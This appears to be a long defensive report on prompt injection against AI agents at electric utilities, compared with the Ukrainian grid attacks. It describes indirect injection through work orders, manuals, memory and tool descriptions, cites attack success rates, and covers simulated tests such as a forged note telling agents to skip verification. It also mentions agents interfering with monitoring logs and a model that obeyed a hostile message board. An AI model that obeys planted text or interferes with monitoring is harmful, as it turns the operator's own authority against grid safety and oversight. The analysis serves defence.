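The companies chose which of these cases to disclose, so nobody can calculate from them how often agents misbehave. The cases do show that an owner can't rely on an agent not to interfere with monitoring. The attackers in Kyiv switched off an event log in 2016 to hide their work, and an agent with the same privileges could destroy the same evidence without hostile intent. Many utilities would struggle to investigate even with their logs intact. One expert told Wilden that most could not reconstruct what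 an AI system had read, what it had done or why. After an unexplained breaker operation, such a utility might not know whether its agent had made a mistake or been manipulated by an outsider.

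## How can an agent's instructions be attacked?

An outsider can redirect a language-model agent by writing text that the agent reads while working. At a utility, the text might be in a work request or an equipment manual. The outsider doesn't need a login to the control system, because the agent already has one. Security specialists have called this prompt injection since 2022. Models released in late 2026 resist it much better than those of a year earlier, but no developer can promise that a model will always resist it.

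### One sequence of text

Suppose a utility's agent summarizes maintenance reports and prepares switching requests. Before each step, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the utility's standing instructions, the operator's request, descriptions of the available tools, the text of the report and the results of earlier tool calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. These predicted tokens may form a sentence of the summary or a tool call.

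Developers can mark where the report begins and ends, and they can train the model to give the utility's instructions priority over anything in the report. These measures make the model less likely to follow a sentence in the report as an order, but they can't stop the report from affecting what the model does next, because the agent has to use the report to summarize it.

An old substation device is safer than a language model in one respect. It carries out commands from anyone who can reach it, but its protocol uses different message types for measurements and commands, so a voltage reading can't turn into an order to open a breaker. The ordinary text a language model reads has no such types, so data can be mistaken for a command.

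### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases in the 1990s. Many websites built commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting a visitor's input into them. A visitor who typed SQL into a form could make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterized queries reliably prevent it. The website sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value even if it contains SQL.

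In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. A database can handle commands and values separately, but a language model only predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

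*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, calls prompt injection a modern form of older injection attacks and cites an attack method that researchers based on SQL injection. David C agrees that both kinds of attack get a system to treat data as instructions, but he objects to the comparison because it can lead developers to expect a complete fix. He has the better case on that point, since nobody has found an equivalent of parameterized queries for text that a model has to interpret.

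David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. If one of those tools opens breakers, a successful injection gives an outsider roughly the same control that the attackers gained with stolen logins in 2015.

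He also warns against filters that block known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He thinks that marking data and training the model lower the risk but never eliminate it, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Where hostile text can enter

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and tries to override the instructions of the company that set up the agent. At a utility, the attacker would need access to the operator's session with the agent, so the ordinary protections for operator accounts also help against this attack.

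An indirect injection arrives in material that the agent retrieves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. Indirect injection is the greater danger for a utility because much of what its staff read comes from contractors, manufacturers and neighboring companies.

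Published tests give some idea of what an agent in OT would read. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which hostile messages arrive as regulatory notices, work requests, manufacturers' advisories and drafts of revised procedures. *ConfGuard* (2026) covers agents that use sensor readings and equipment manuals to decide how urgently a machine needs maintenance. The researchers wrote 200 hostile manual passages meant to change that decision, for example by forcing a replacement, suppressing maintenance or halting operation.

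Another 200 passages leave the urgency rating correct but change a different detail, such as the part number or the certification a technician needs. The researchers expected their defense to miss these because it protects only the urgency rating. A further 100 test cases combine altered sensor readings with a manual passage that blames the anomaly on a faulty instrument. A person might well accept that explanation too, because instruments do fail.

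Logs are another source of hostile text, because some of what they record comes from outsiders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies language models that help security staff read such logs, and finds that current commercial models largely resist direct injection patterns. The study covers office IT, but a utility might give an agent the same job on its control network.

An agent can also receive hostile text from other agents. OpenAI gave two of its models a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board full of improper requests, such as approving illicit access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the board's instructions in 52 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the 52 percent figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary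 use.

### Memory, tool descriptions and training data

Some agents save notes between tasks. If an attacker plants a sentence in a document and the agent saves it as a preference or rule, the agent may apply it to later, unrelated tasks without further action by the attacker. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) gives the example of a stored rule that a certain kind of task can skip its audit steps. Like a changed relay setting, a planted rule may have no effect until a particular situation arises. Deleting the document doesn't remove the rule, so investigators would also have to examine what the agent has stored.

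An attacker can also tamper with the descriptions of an agent's tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, which some industrial connectors use, each tool has a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the agent's software collects this information when a user registers the server that offers the tools. The agent then uses it to choose a tool for each task, so a misleading description can affect the agent before it opens any documents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Tool results are also free text, so a compromised connector could supply both a false description and hostile instructions.

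Tampering with training data changes the model itself. The agencies warn that corrupted data can degrade or bias an agent's decisions. Clearing the agent's memory or replacing its tools would not undo the damage, and a utility that buys a finished model can rarely inspect its training data.

An attacker may also falsify the measurements an agent relies on without changing its instructions. An agent that receives a false voltage reading can follow its instructions correctly and still make a harmful change. This differs from prompt injection, but an attacker can combine the two, as in *ConfGuard*'s test cases with altered sensor readings.

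### How often attacks succeed

Researchers once measured resistance to injection with benchmarks such as InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The survey of agent threats reports that attacks on leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time in InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since trained their models specifically to resist such attacks.

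Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the table gives the number of attempts for each.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
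| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding agent, adaptive attacker, without safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
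| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan's collected attacks, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

Gray Swan, a security company, tests AI models for several developers. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that attacks on some rival models succeeded up to 92 percent of the time. The 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

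Attacks succeed less often against newer models. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, and from 27.0 to 8.5 percent between OpenAI's two models. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the same kind of external benchmark.

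Comparing companies is harder. Opus 5 has a lower rate than Astra, but the two tests may have used different attacks, and only Astra's result is described as having safeguards on. Results from the same company can also seem inconsistent. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, yet 7 percent of single coding attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded. The most likely explanation is that the later test was harder, since few would expect the newer model to be that much worse.

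Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Anthropic disclosed this, but under a reassuring headline, and the researchers found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A utility that updates its agent to a newer model can't assume that the agent has become harder to redirect.

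### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks, such as the 1,810 that Gray Swan used on Astra, shows how a model handles attempts written in advance. An adaptive attacker studies its failed attempts and changes the next one. Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, does this, and VentureBeat reports that Shade produced the Opus 4.8 coding results.

OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test modeled on an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to IT Brief UK. Results from human testers may therefore greatly understate what a capable automated attacker could do.

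GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and Astra failed 0.21 percent of the time. Astra's failure rate against direct attacks was 0.01 percent. These rates are low partly because OpenAI trained the models against the same kind of attacker it used to test them. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company, so Astra's higher failure rate against them is better evidence of how it would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

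TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. The tests cover coding, browsing and office software. To open a breaker, an attacker would also need to get text to an agent that has a tool for opening it. Any later check on the command would lower the odds further. The tests also provide little evidence of how a model would judge a plausible but false work order, which is harder to recognize than a request to steal data.

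### What a hundred attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt then fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has a 63 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Even if the model resists 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who keeps trying would probably get through. Each attempt may also take little effort. An agent that reads hundreds of outage requests a night gives anyone who can submit them many chances.

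Real attempts are not independent, however, and the results for Opus 4.5 show it. With a 4.7 percent chance per attempt, independence predicts a 38 percent chance of success within 10 attempts and over 99 percent within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent. (That the second figure matches the worked example is a coincidence, because the rate per attempt was almost five times higher.)

The gap most likely exists because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that one attempt in a hundred succeeds in every scenario, or that every attempt succeeds in one scenario out of a hundred and none succeed in the rest. In the second case, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have the same 1 percent chance of success as a single attempt. Real models are somewhere in between, so the simple formula tends to overstate how much an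 attacker gains by repetition alone.

Other departures from independence favor the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may grow faster than the formula predicts. An attack that has worked once will probably work again on the same model. If many utilities buy the same agent, one successful text could work at all of them, much as attackers used shared default passwords to get into one Polish wind farm after another.

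Failed attempts can also help the defender. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that a company that monitors failed tool calls may notice them doing so. If a utility shut its agent down after the third of 100 suspicious work orders, it would never face the other 97.

Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt about whether an agent is secure. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of what a real attacker would try, the true success rate is probably below 1 in 2,000. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, 100 attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one success. But nobody knows whether the attempts were typical, and Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might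 succeed. He accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but advises against using a system in production if an injection could cause irreversible damage. By that standard, letting an agent replace a device's firmware is much harder to justify than letting it open a breaker.

### Tests in a simulated control room

Lee and colleagues, from the AI security company AIM Intelligence and the Korean nuclear research institute KAERI, tested a team of five language-model agents that ran a simulated nuclear plant. Their roles included senior reactor operator, turbine operator and safety adviser. The attacker could send messages as an outsider, as a supposed manager or maintenance worker, as a supplier, or through a compromised assistant that the operators might consult. The attacker could not write directly to the agents' internal message system or touch the plant.

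The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. This makes the result easier to trust than if another language model had judged whether the agents' replies sounded dangerous.

Four leading models each faced the same 149 attack sessions of up to ten messages. Between 8.7 and 12.1 percent of the sessions succeeded against each model, or roughly 13 to 18 sessions. These rates were similar, but the models failed on different attacks. About a third of the sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Testing one model is therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work on another, and a utility that changes models may replace one set of weaknesses with a different set.

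Adding the same set of safeguards, or the same safety adviser, could reduce successful attacks on one model and increase them on another. Lee and colleagues' simulation required approval for high-impact actions, but a fixed program stood in for the human approver, so the test can't show how often a real supervisor would have refused.

An automated attacker originally wrote each message after seeing a summary of how the agents had responded to the last one. The comparison then replayed those messages unchanged, so the attacker could not adapt to the model being tested. Lee and colleagues say the results don't estimate the most damage a tailored attack could do to each model. The plant was also a simplified text simulation, so a rate of one session in ten there doesn't predict the rate in a real control room.

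Many of the messages relied on false authority, urgency or trust built up over several turns. These tactics also work on people, including the office staff at the Ukrainian power companies who fell for the phishing emails. Even an agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data might act on a forged advisory if acting on advisories is part of its job.

### An injected note on a simulated grid

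*Agreement Is Not Assurance* tests three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in a setting closer to a substation: a simulated distribution grid with 26 solar installations. Each agent received requests to let some installations export more power. Too much export would push the voltage above its permitted limit, so the agent had to decide whether to approve, reduce or reject each request, or pass it to a person.

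The simulated attacker falsified the measurements from the solar installations, which made the voltage look lower than it was. The agents could check by reading customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control, and they usually did so without being told to. The false data alone led to no violations in 174 unsafe requests across the three models, while a simple program that trusted the official estimate approved every unsafe request.

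The experiment then added a note, supposedly from the company that managed the solar installations, stating that verification was not required. Each model received 29 unsafe requests with the note. Haiku approved two without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place, and Opus approved none. When the agents' instructions included rules for checking requests, the note caused no violations in any model.

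The agents resisted the note well, but the test was small and the attack mild. Opus had no failures in 29 cases, which is too few to rule out a true failure rate of around 10 percent. The note was also the same each time, and nobody adjusted it when it failed. An accidental error in the grid's records did slightly more harm. When a solar installation was listed on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases, Haiku's decisions caused four violations in 23 unsafe requests, and Sonnet's caused one.

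Sonnet's failure is harder to guard against than Haiku's. A supervisor who saw that an agent had read no meters would have reason to question its approval. But twelve meter readings look like a careful check, and only a supervisor who knew the grid well could see that they came from the wrong places.

### No public case in the field

As of late 2026, there is no public case of an attacker using prompt injection to make a utility's own agent change control equipment. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents in general. In the nearest OT incidents, such as the Siemens campaign that Infosecurity Magazine reported, the AI belonged to the attackers.

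The lack of cases is only weak evidence that utilities are safe. Few utilities are known to let a language-model agent change live equipment, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack might also be hard to recognize. The Australian guidance describes a fictional company whose purchasing agent has access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then has the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The company's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action under its own account. If an attacker used an agent this way to operate a breaker, the control server's log would likewise show an ordinary command from the agent.

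## Which parts of the Ukrainian access-path analysis apply to AI agents?

An attack through a utility's AI agent would end much as the attacks in Ukraine did, with trusted software sending a valid command to a substation device. The attackers in Ukraine first spent weeks or months getting into networks and, in most cases, collecting logins, whereas someone who redirects an agent would use a login and a connection that the utility had already set up for it. A utility can still protect itself by analyzing access paths, but it has to trace the text an agent reads as well as the agent's network connections.

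The agent in this comparison reads outside documents and can send commands through the control server. No utility has publicly confirmed running such an agent on live substation equipment, so the evidence about agents comes from tests and from how they work.

### The attack, stage by stage

| Stage | Ukraine, 2015 to 2022 | Redirected agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Phishing or an internet-facing server gave the attackers a foothold on a computer | The agent reads a hostile document | Partial |
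| Credentials | Stolen logins and newly created accounts | The agent's own account | Weak |
| Crossing into the control network | VPNs, a machine reachable from the office, a hypervisor | A data feed that the utility built | Partial |
| Program that issues the command | The utility's control software, or malware that imitates it | The agent's command tool and the control server | Strong, especially with October 2022 |
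| Device | Mostly breakers | Whatever the agent's tools can change | Strong for breakers |
| Recovery | Manual operation, with the attackers sabotaging repairs | Manual operation, plus a search for the text responsible | Partial |

An attack on an AI agent, like the 2015 attack in Ukraine, can begin with a message from an outsider. The 2015 phishing emails installed malware, but text that redirects an agent installs nothing, so antivirus software would have no malicious program to find. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, assumes an attacker who can change only what the agent reads, and not the agent itself, its standing instructions or its tools.

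An attacker without a foothold in the network also has a harder task. The intruders in Ukraine could explore the networks and learn how each company's control software worked. An outsider who submits a false work order may never find out how the agent responded, unless it causes a power outage. An attacker who can buy the same agent might practice on a copy, but the copy would not have the utility's documents or its list of breakers.

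The comparison is weakest for credentials. Multi-factor authentication on the VPNs would have made the credentials stolen in 2015 much less useful. An agent is already logged in when it receives the hostile text, and it would still pass another identity check afterward.

Attackers can steal an agent's credentials too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they can get the secret keys or tokens an agent uses to identify itself to other software if an organization never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. The conventional defenses against credential theft would apply, but they don't stop an attacker who changes what the agent reads without stealing its key.

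In 2016, the attackers probably entered the control network through a machine they could reach from the office side. An agent that reads contractors' documents and commands equipment connects the two sides by design, although only text has to cross. CISA warned in its 2016 alert that connected networks attract attackers because trust between them can turn one compromised point into much wider access. E-ISAC and SANS advise defenders to ask why each trusted path exists and to remove any path whose purpose doesn't justify the risk. This advice suits agents well because someone at the utility chose each of the agent's sources.

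The analysis applies most closely to the program that issues the command. In October 2022, a native tool on the control server probably sent the intruders' list of commands to the substations. A redirected agent would likewise send its command through an approved tool. Neither attack needs malware written for a grid protocol. Some companies let only approved programs run on control computers, but E-ISAC and SANS point out that this does not stop the misuse of authorized software.

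Proska and colleagues note that programs in the control server's own language can start on a schedule or when a measurement changes, as well as when an operator or engineer clicks something on the screen. The server was therefore built to carry out some commands that no person had chosen at that moment. This makes the match with AI agents closer, because a command from an agent would not look unusual.

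Attackers would have less control over an AI agent, however. In October 2022 they wrote the list of commands themselves, and the program executed it as written. A language model may refuse a hostile request, pick the wrong breaker or ask an operator what to do. This unreliability would make it hard to black out many substations at a chosen minute, but it matters less if one wrong operation would do enough harm.

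From the control server onward, the two attacks are identical. The damage depends on how deep the agent's write access goes. Slowik (2018), in slides for a conference talk, places the hand-operated attack on an engineering workstation, while other accounts of 2015 describe dispatchers' machines. Either way, no attacker in Ukraine is confirmed to have changed a relay's settings or control logic. An agent that can load its own engineering work into substation devices would give an attacker a way to do so.

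If a redirected agent opened breakers, crews could close them by hand, as they did in Ukraine. Recovery might be easier than it was there, because the agent could wipe computers or corrupt firmware only if its tools reached those systems. Staff would find it harder to know when the danger had passed, though. A company can disable a stolen login or rebuild an infected computer, but with an agent, staff have to find the text that redirected it, remove every copy and check whether the agent saved any of it. If they restart the agent too early, it may read the same document and send the same command.

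The defenders would also have less warning. E-ISAC and SANS divide an attack on a control system into an intrusion, in which the attackers break in and gather information, and a later attack on the physical process. They see the long intrusion as the defenders' best opportunity, and in 2015 it lasted more than six months. An attacker who works through an agent can skip most of the intrusion. The attacker mainly still needs to learn what the agent reads, and much of that may happen outside the utility's network, where the utility's monitoring can't detect it.

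### The confused deputy

The mismatch over credentials is an old problem in computer security. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file for it to write debugging information to. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language. It kept these in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory.

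One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a login or tampered with a program. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters," because it had Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging information. It had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using.

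A utility's agent would be in the same position, because it has the utility's authority to open a breaker but acts partly on the words of contractors who lack that authority. The control server checks whether the agent's account may open the breaker, finds that it may, and sends the command. The request does not show that the idea came from a contractor.

Hardy also asked when the compiler had become unsafe. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it "became wrong" when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent can become unsafe in the same way. If it only summarizes work orders, a hostile order can produce a misleading summary but can't directly move a breaker. Once someone adds a tool for opening breakers, the same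 order becomes much more dangerous, although the model and its instructions have not changed. A reviewer who tests only the new tool would miss the problem.

Tymshare could not easily solve the problem by adding checks. Having the compiler refuse the billing file's name would still leave other sensitive files exposed, and having it refuse the whole directory would block some legitimate requests. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

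Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, each of which identifies a particular file and gives permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output to it. This works because the compiler's code uses each capability for one known purpose. A language model has no code that fixes the purpose of each permission, so it might use the utility's permission for the contractor's purpose even if the permissions are separate.

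*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. It related the definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted information can influence trusted results. A utility applying this idea would ask whose information can affect a command, as well as who may send one.

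In most of the Ukrainian attacks, the intruders used other people's logins or took over whole machines, rather than tricking a trusted program into misusing its own access (a confused-deputy attack). Even in October 2022, they already controlled the computer that ran the control server, so they didn't need to trick the program that sent their commands. An attack that tricks an AI agent would resemble the October 2022 attack in what the control server does, but not in how the attacker gains control. Identity checks can expose an impostor, but they don't catch a confused deputy because it uses its own valid credentials.

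### A toy network with two routes

Suppose a small utility has one breaker, and an outsider can reach it only by this login route:

internet → office computer → VPN login → workstation → control server → breaker

If the utility secures the VPN login, and the protection is perfect, the outsider can't reach the breaker.

The utility then adds an agent to speed up maintenance. Contractors describe planned jobs in a web form, and the agent reads their work orders. When a job requires a dead line, the agent tells the control server to open the breaker. This creates a text route:

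internet → web form → agent → control server → breaker

The VPN login does not protect this route. The form may have its own password, but the utility intended that password only to let contractors describe their work.

The two routes share a single link, from the control server to the breaker. Cutting that link closes both, but it also prevents dispatchers from operating the breaker remotely. Otherwise the utility needs one cut on each route. The login route has four other links and the text route has three, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs to choose from. Some of the options are:

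| Cut | Login route | Text route |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the VPN login | Closed | Open |
| Disconnect the workstation from the control server | Closed | Open |
| Stop the agent from reading the web form | Open | Closed |
| Remove the agent's write access | Open | Closed |
| Secure the VPN login and remove the agent's write access | Closed | Closed |
| Block all commands from the control server to the breaker | Closed | Closed |

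An ordinary network diagram might not reveal the text route. The work orders probably sit in a database that the agent connects to when it fetches new ones. The diagram would then show an outgoing connection from the agent, which a firewall that blocks all incoming connections would allow. The contractor's text would reach the agent in the database's reply. To find such routes, the utility has to list everything the agent reads and who can write it, then trace what those writers rely on until it reaches people it doesn't trust.

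In the toy network, this search turns up one more route. Office staff can enter work orders too, so an intruder who has infected an office computer, as the attackers did in 2015, could enter a false one:

internet → office computer → work-order database → agent → control server → breaker

Neither securing the VPN login nor taking down the web form closes this route. Removing the agent's write access closes both this route and the web-form route. Cutting a route close to the command, rather than at a single source, also protects against sources that nobody thought to list.

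If the utility leaves the text route in place, screening work orders for anything that looks like an instruction to the agent may not be enough, because false information can also mislead the agent. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted hostile text in six kinds of industrial task, including turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. In that task, attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded 58 percent of the time, and attempts to replace true information with false information succeeded 97 percent of the time. Three of the five models were small open models that were old by 2026, so these averages look worse than a current commercial agent's would, and the results for the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, are more informative. Across all six tasks, it never obeyed an override but accepted false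 information in 45 percent of trials.

Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles an ordinary part of the job. A filter that looks for commands could easily miss it. In the toy network, a false statement about which line a crew will work on could be enough to get the wrong breaker opened. The experiment used invented documents and checked only whether the planted content appeared in the output. It therefore shows that false facts can get into a work order, but not that anyone would act on them.

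OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar way to trace routes, called source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the toy network, the web form is a source and the breaker command is a sink, and neither does much harm without the other.

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A contractor can't open the breaker, so the agent shouldn't be able to open it while handling a contractor's order. To apply the rule properly, the utility has to track the order's text through every copy, because the contractor may still influence the command if one agent summarizes the order and another acts on the summary.

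### Are deceived agents any different from deceived people?

People fall for false messages too. Office workers at the Ukrainian companies opened the phishing emails in 2015, and a forged work order might lead a dispatcher to open a breaker. If so, a utility could treat an agent as another employee whom an outsider might deceive.

OpenAI makes a good case for this view by comparing an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to get refunds through lies or threats, so its software limits the refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in a similar job and to apply the same ones to the agent.

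The objection is correct that text routes existed before AI. The one in the toy network would exist even if a person read the work orders and opened the breaker. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent makes such a route more dangerous. It might, because agents may be easier to deceive than people, and the best evidence on this comes from online shopping.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave people and six agents web tasks containing dark patterns, which are designs that steer users toward choices they didn't intend, such as a preselected paid extra. In 600 tasks generated for the study, the designs worked on people 31 percent of the time and on the agents 60 to 79 percent of the time. In 100 tasks from real websites, the rates were 33 percent for people and 55 to 71 percent for agents. The agents almost always completed the generated tasks without the deceptive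 designs, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

*SusBench* (2025) instead found that 29 people and five agents avoided deceptive designs at similar rates when the designs were inserted into 55 real websites. The participants had a median age of 25 and shopped online every week, so they may not represent people in general. *DECEPTICON* found people far more resistant, relative to agents, than *SusBench* did, and the choice of designs probably matters a great deal. Reviewers criticized *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) for having no human baseline, and the researchers replied that they could not borrow one from earlier studies because those had used different designs and scenarios.

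All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none involved trained grid operators. Nobody has published a test that gives the same forged work orders to dispatchers and agents, so it is unknown which would make more mistakes.

Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, are much more confident that language models are more gullible than people. They argue that people are protected by instincts, social experience, workplace procedures and an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels wrong. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it. They also give a counterexample in which a caller who pretended to be a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. In the simulated grid of *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, the agents usually checked customers' meters without being told to, which is close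 to what a careful person would do.

Even if agents and people are equally easy to deceive, agents might do more harm because they work faster. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. In 2015 the attackers worked by hand, slowly enough for operators to intervene, but a year later Industroyer removed that limit by automating the commands. The evidence that automation adds speed is therefore good, but it is still an inference that supervisors would fail to stop a redirected agent. A command tool that accepts only one operation every few minutes would remove most of the agent's speed advantage.

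Agents and people also differ in how they respond to repeated attacks, though the sources here measure this only for agents. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which an email imitated routine office correspondence. It worked in 50 percent of tests with the same request from the user, so an attacker whose email failed could send it again. Gray Swan's injection tests also found that more attempts led to more successes. Common sense suggests that a dispatcher who rejected a strange order on Monday would probably recognize it on Tuesday and might warn a colleague. An agent that starts each task without a memory of the last one would not recognize the order. However, people also get tired and may give in to repeated requests to make them stop.

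An attacker might also exploit the same weakness in many copies of an agent. The 2015 attackers had to learn a different control system at each company, but an attacker might not have to if the companies all used the same agent.

The evidence for this is indirect, because no published test has tried one hostile text on several utilities' versions of the same agent. In *DECEPTICON*, designs that put obstacles in the way of the user's goal worked at least 86 percent of the time on every agent, across models from three companies, and 44 percent of the time on people. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no attack session that defeated all four models in their simulated control room. The two results are compatible if models share a weakness for certain tactics but respond differently to any particular message. Copies of one model should have more in common than models from different companies,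 but each utility would give its copy different instructions, tools and documents.

People share weaknesses as well. Staff at all three companies apparently fell for similar emails in 2015. But each successful email gave the attackers access only to an office computer, and they still had much more to do before they could operate a breaker.

The reply about accountability has the least evidence behind it. A dispatcher can explain a decision, be retrained or lose the job, and knowing this gives them a reason to be careful. An agent has no comparable stake, so responsibility falls on whoever chose it, configured it or approved its access. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional case in which several agents together make a wrong payment and nobody can work out which decision caused it. It also notes that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt, which would make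 it harder to reconstruct an incident by repeating it.

Investigators might still learn more from an agent than from a person if the utility has kept good records. The US team that went to Ukraine had to rely largely on what staff remembered. An agent's software can store every document it read and every tool call it made. Those records can show what the model had read before it acted, though they can't establish with certainty why it chose the action.

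An agent that reads contractors' forms and can also operate breakers adds risk even if it is no more gullible than a person, because it combines two jobs that the Ukrainian companies had kept apart. The people known to have fallen for the phishing emails in 2015 were office workers who did not operate breakers. The attackers had to find logins, cross into another network and learn the control software before the deception was of any use to them. Dispatchers do act on written requests, so the separation was never complete, but a utility that gives both jobs to one agent removes most of the steps that took the attackers months.

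## Which official recommendations hold when the agent itself is the target?

If an attacker redirects the agent, official security recommendations help when they limit what the agent's account can do. Recommendations to check who is using the account mostly fail, because the agent is the authorized user. Much of the official advice was meant to keep intruders out, and the newer guidance on AI is voluntary.

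The agent in the toy network is a useful test case: it reads contractors' work orders and can open breakers through the control server. The attacker controls only the text of an order. A measure blocks the attack if no wording of an order can lead to a harmful command, and limits the damage if the agent can still send such a command but with less effect.

### US advice after the 2015 blackout

In its 2016 alert, CISA advised utilities to limit remote access wherever possible and to give vendors no permanent connection to the control network. It said that an operator should control each remote connection, and that the connection should end after a set time. CISA compared this to "lock out, tag out," in which a worker padlocks a machine's switch in the off position before repairing it.

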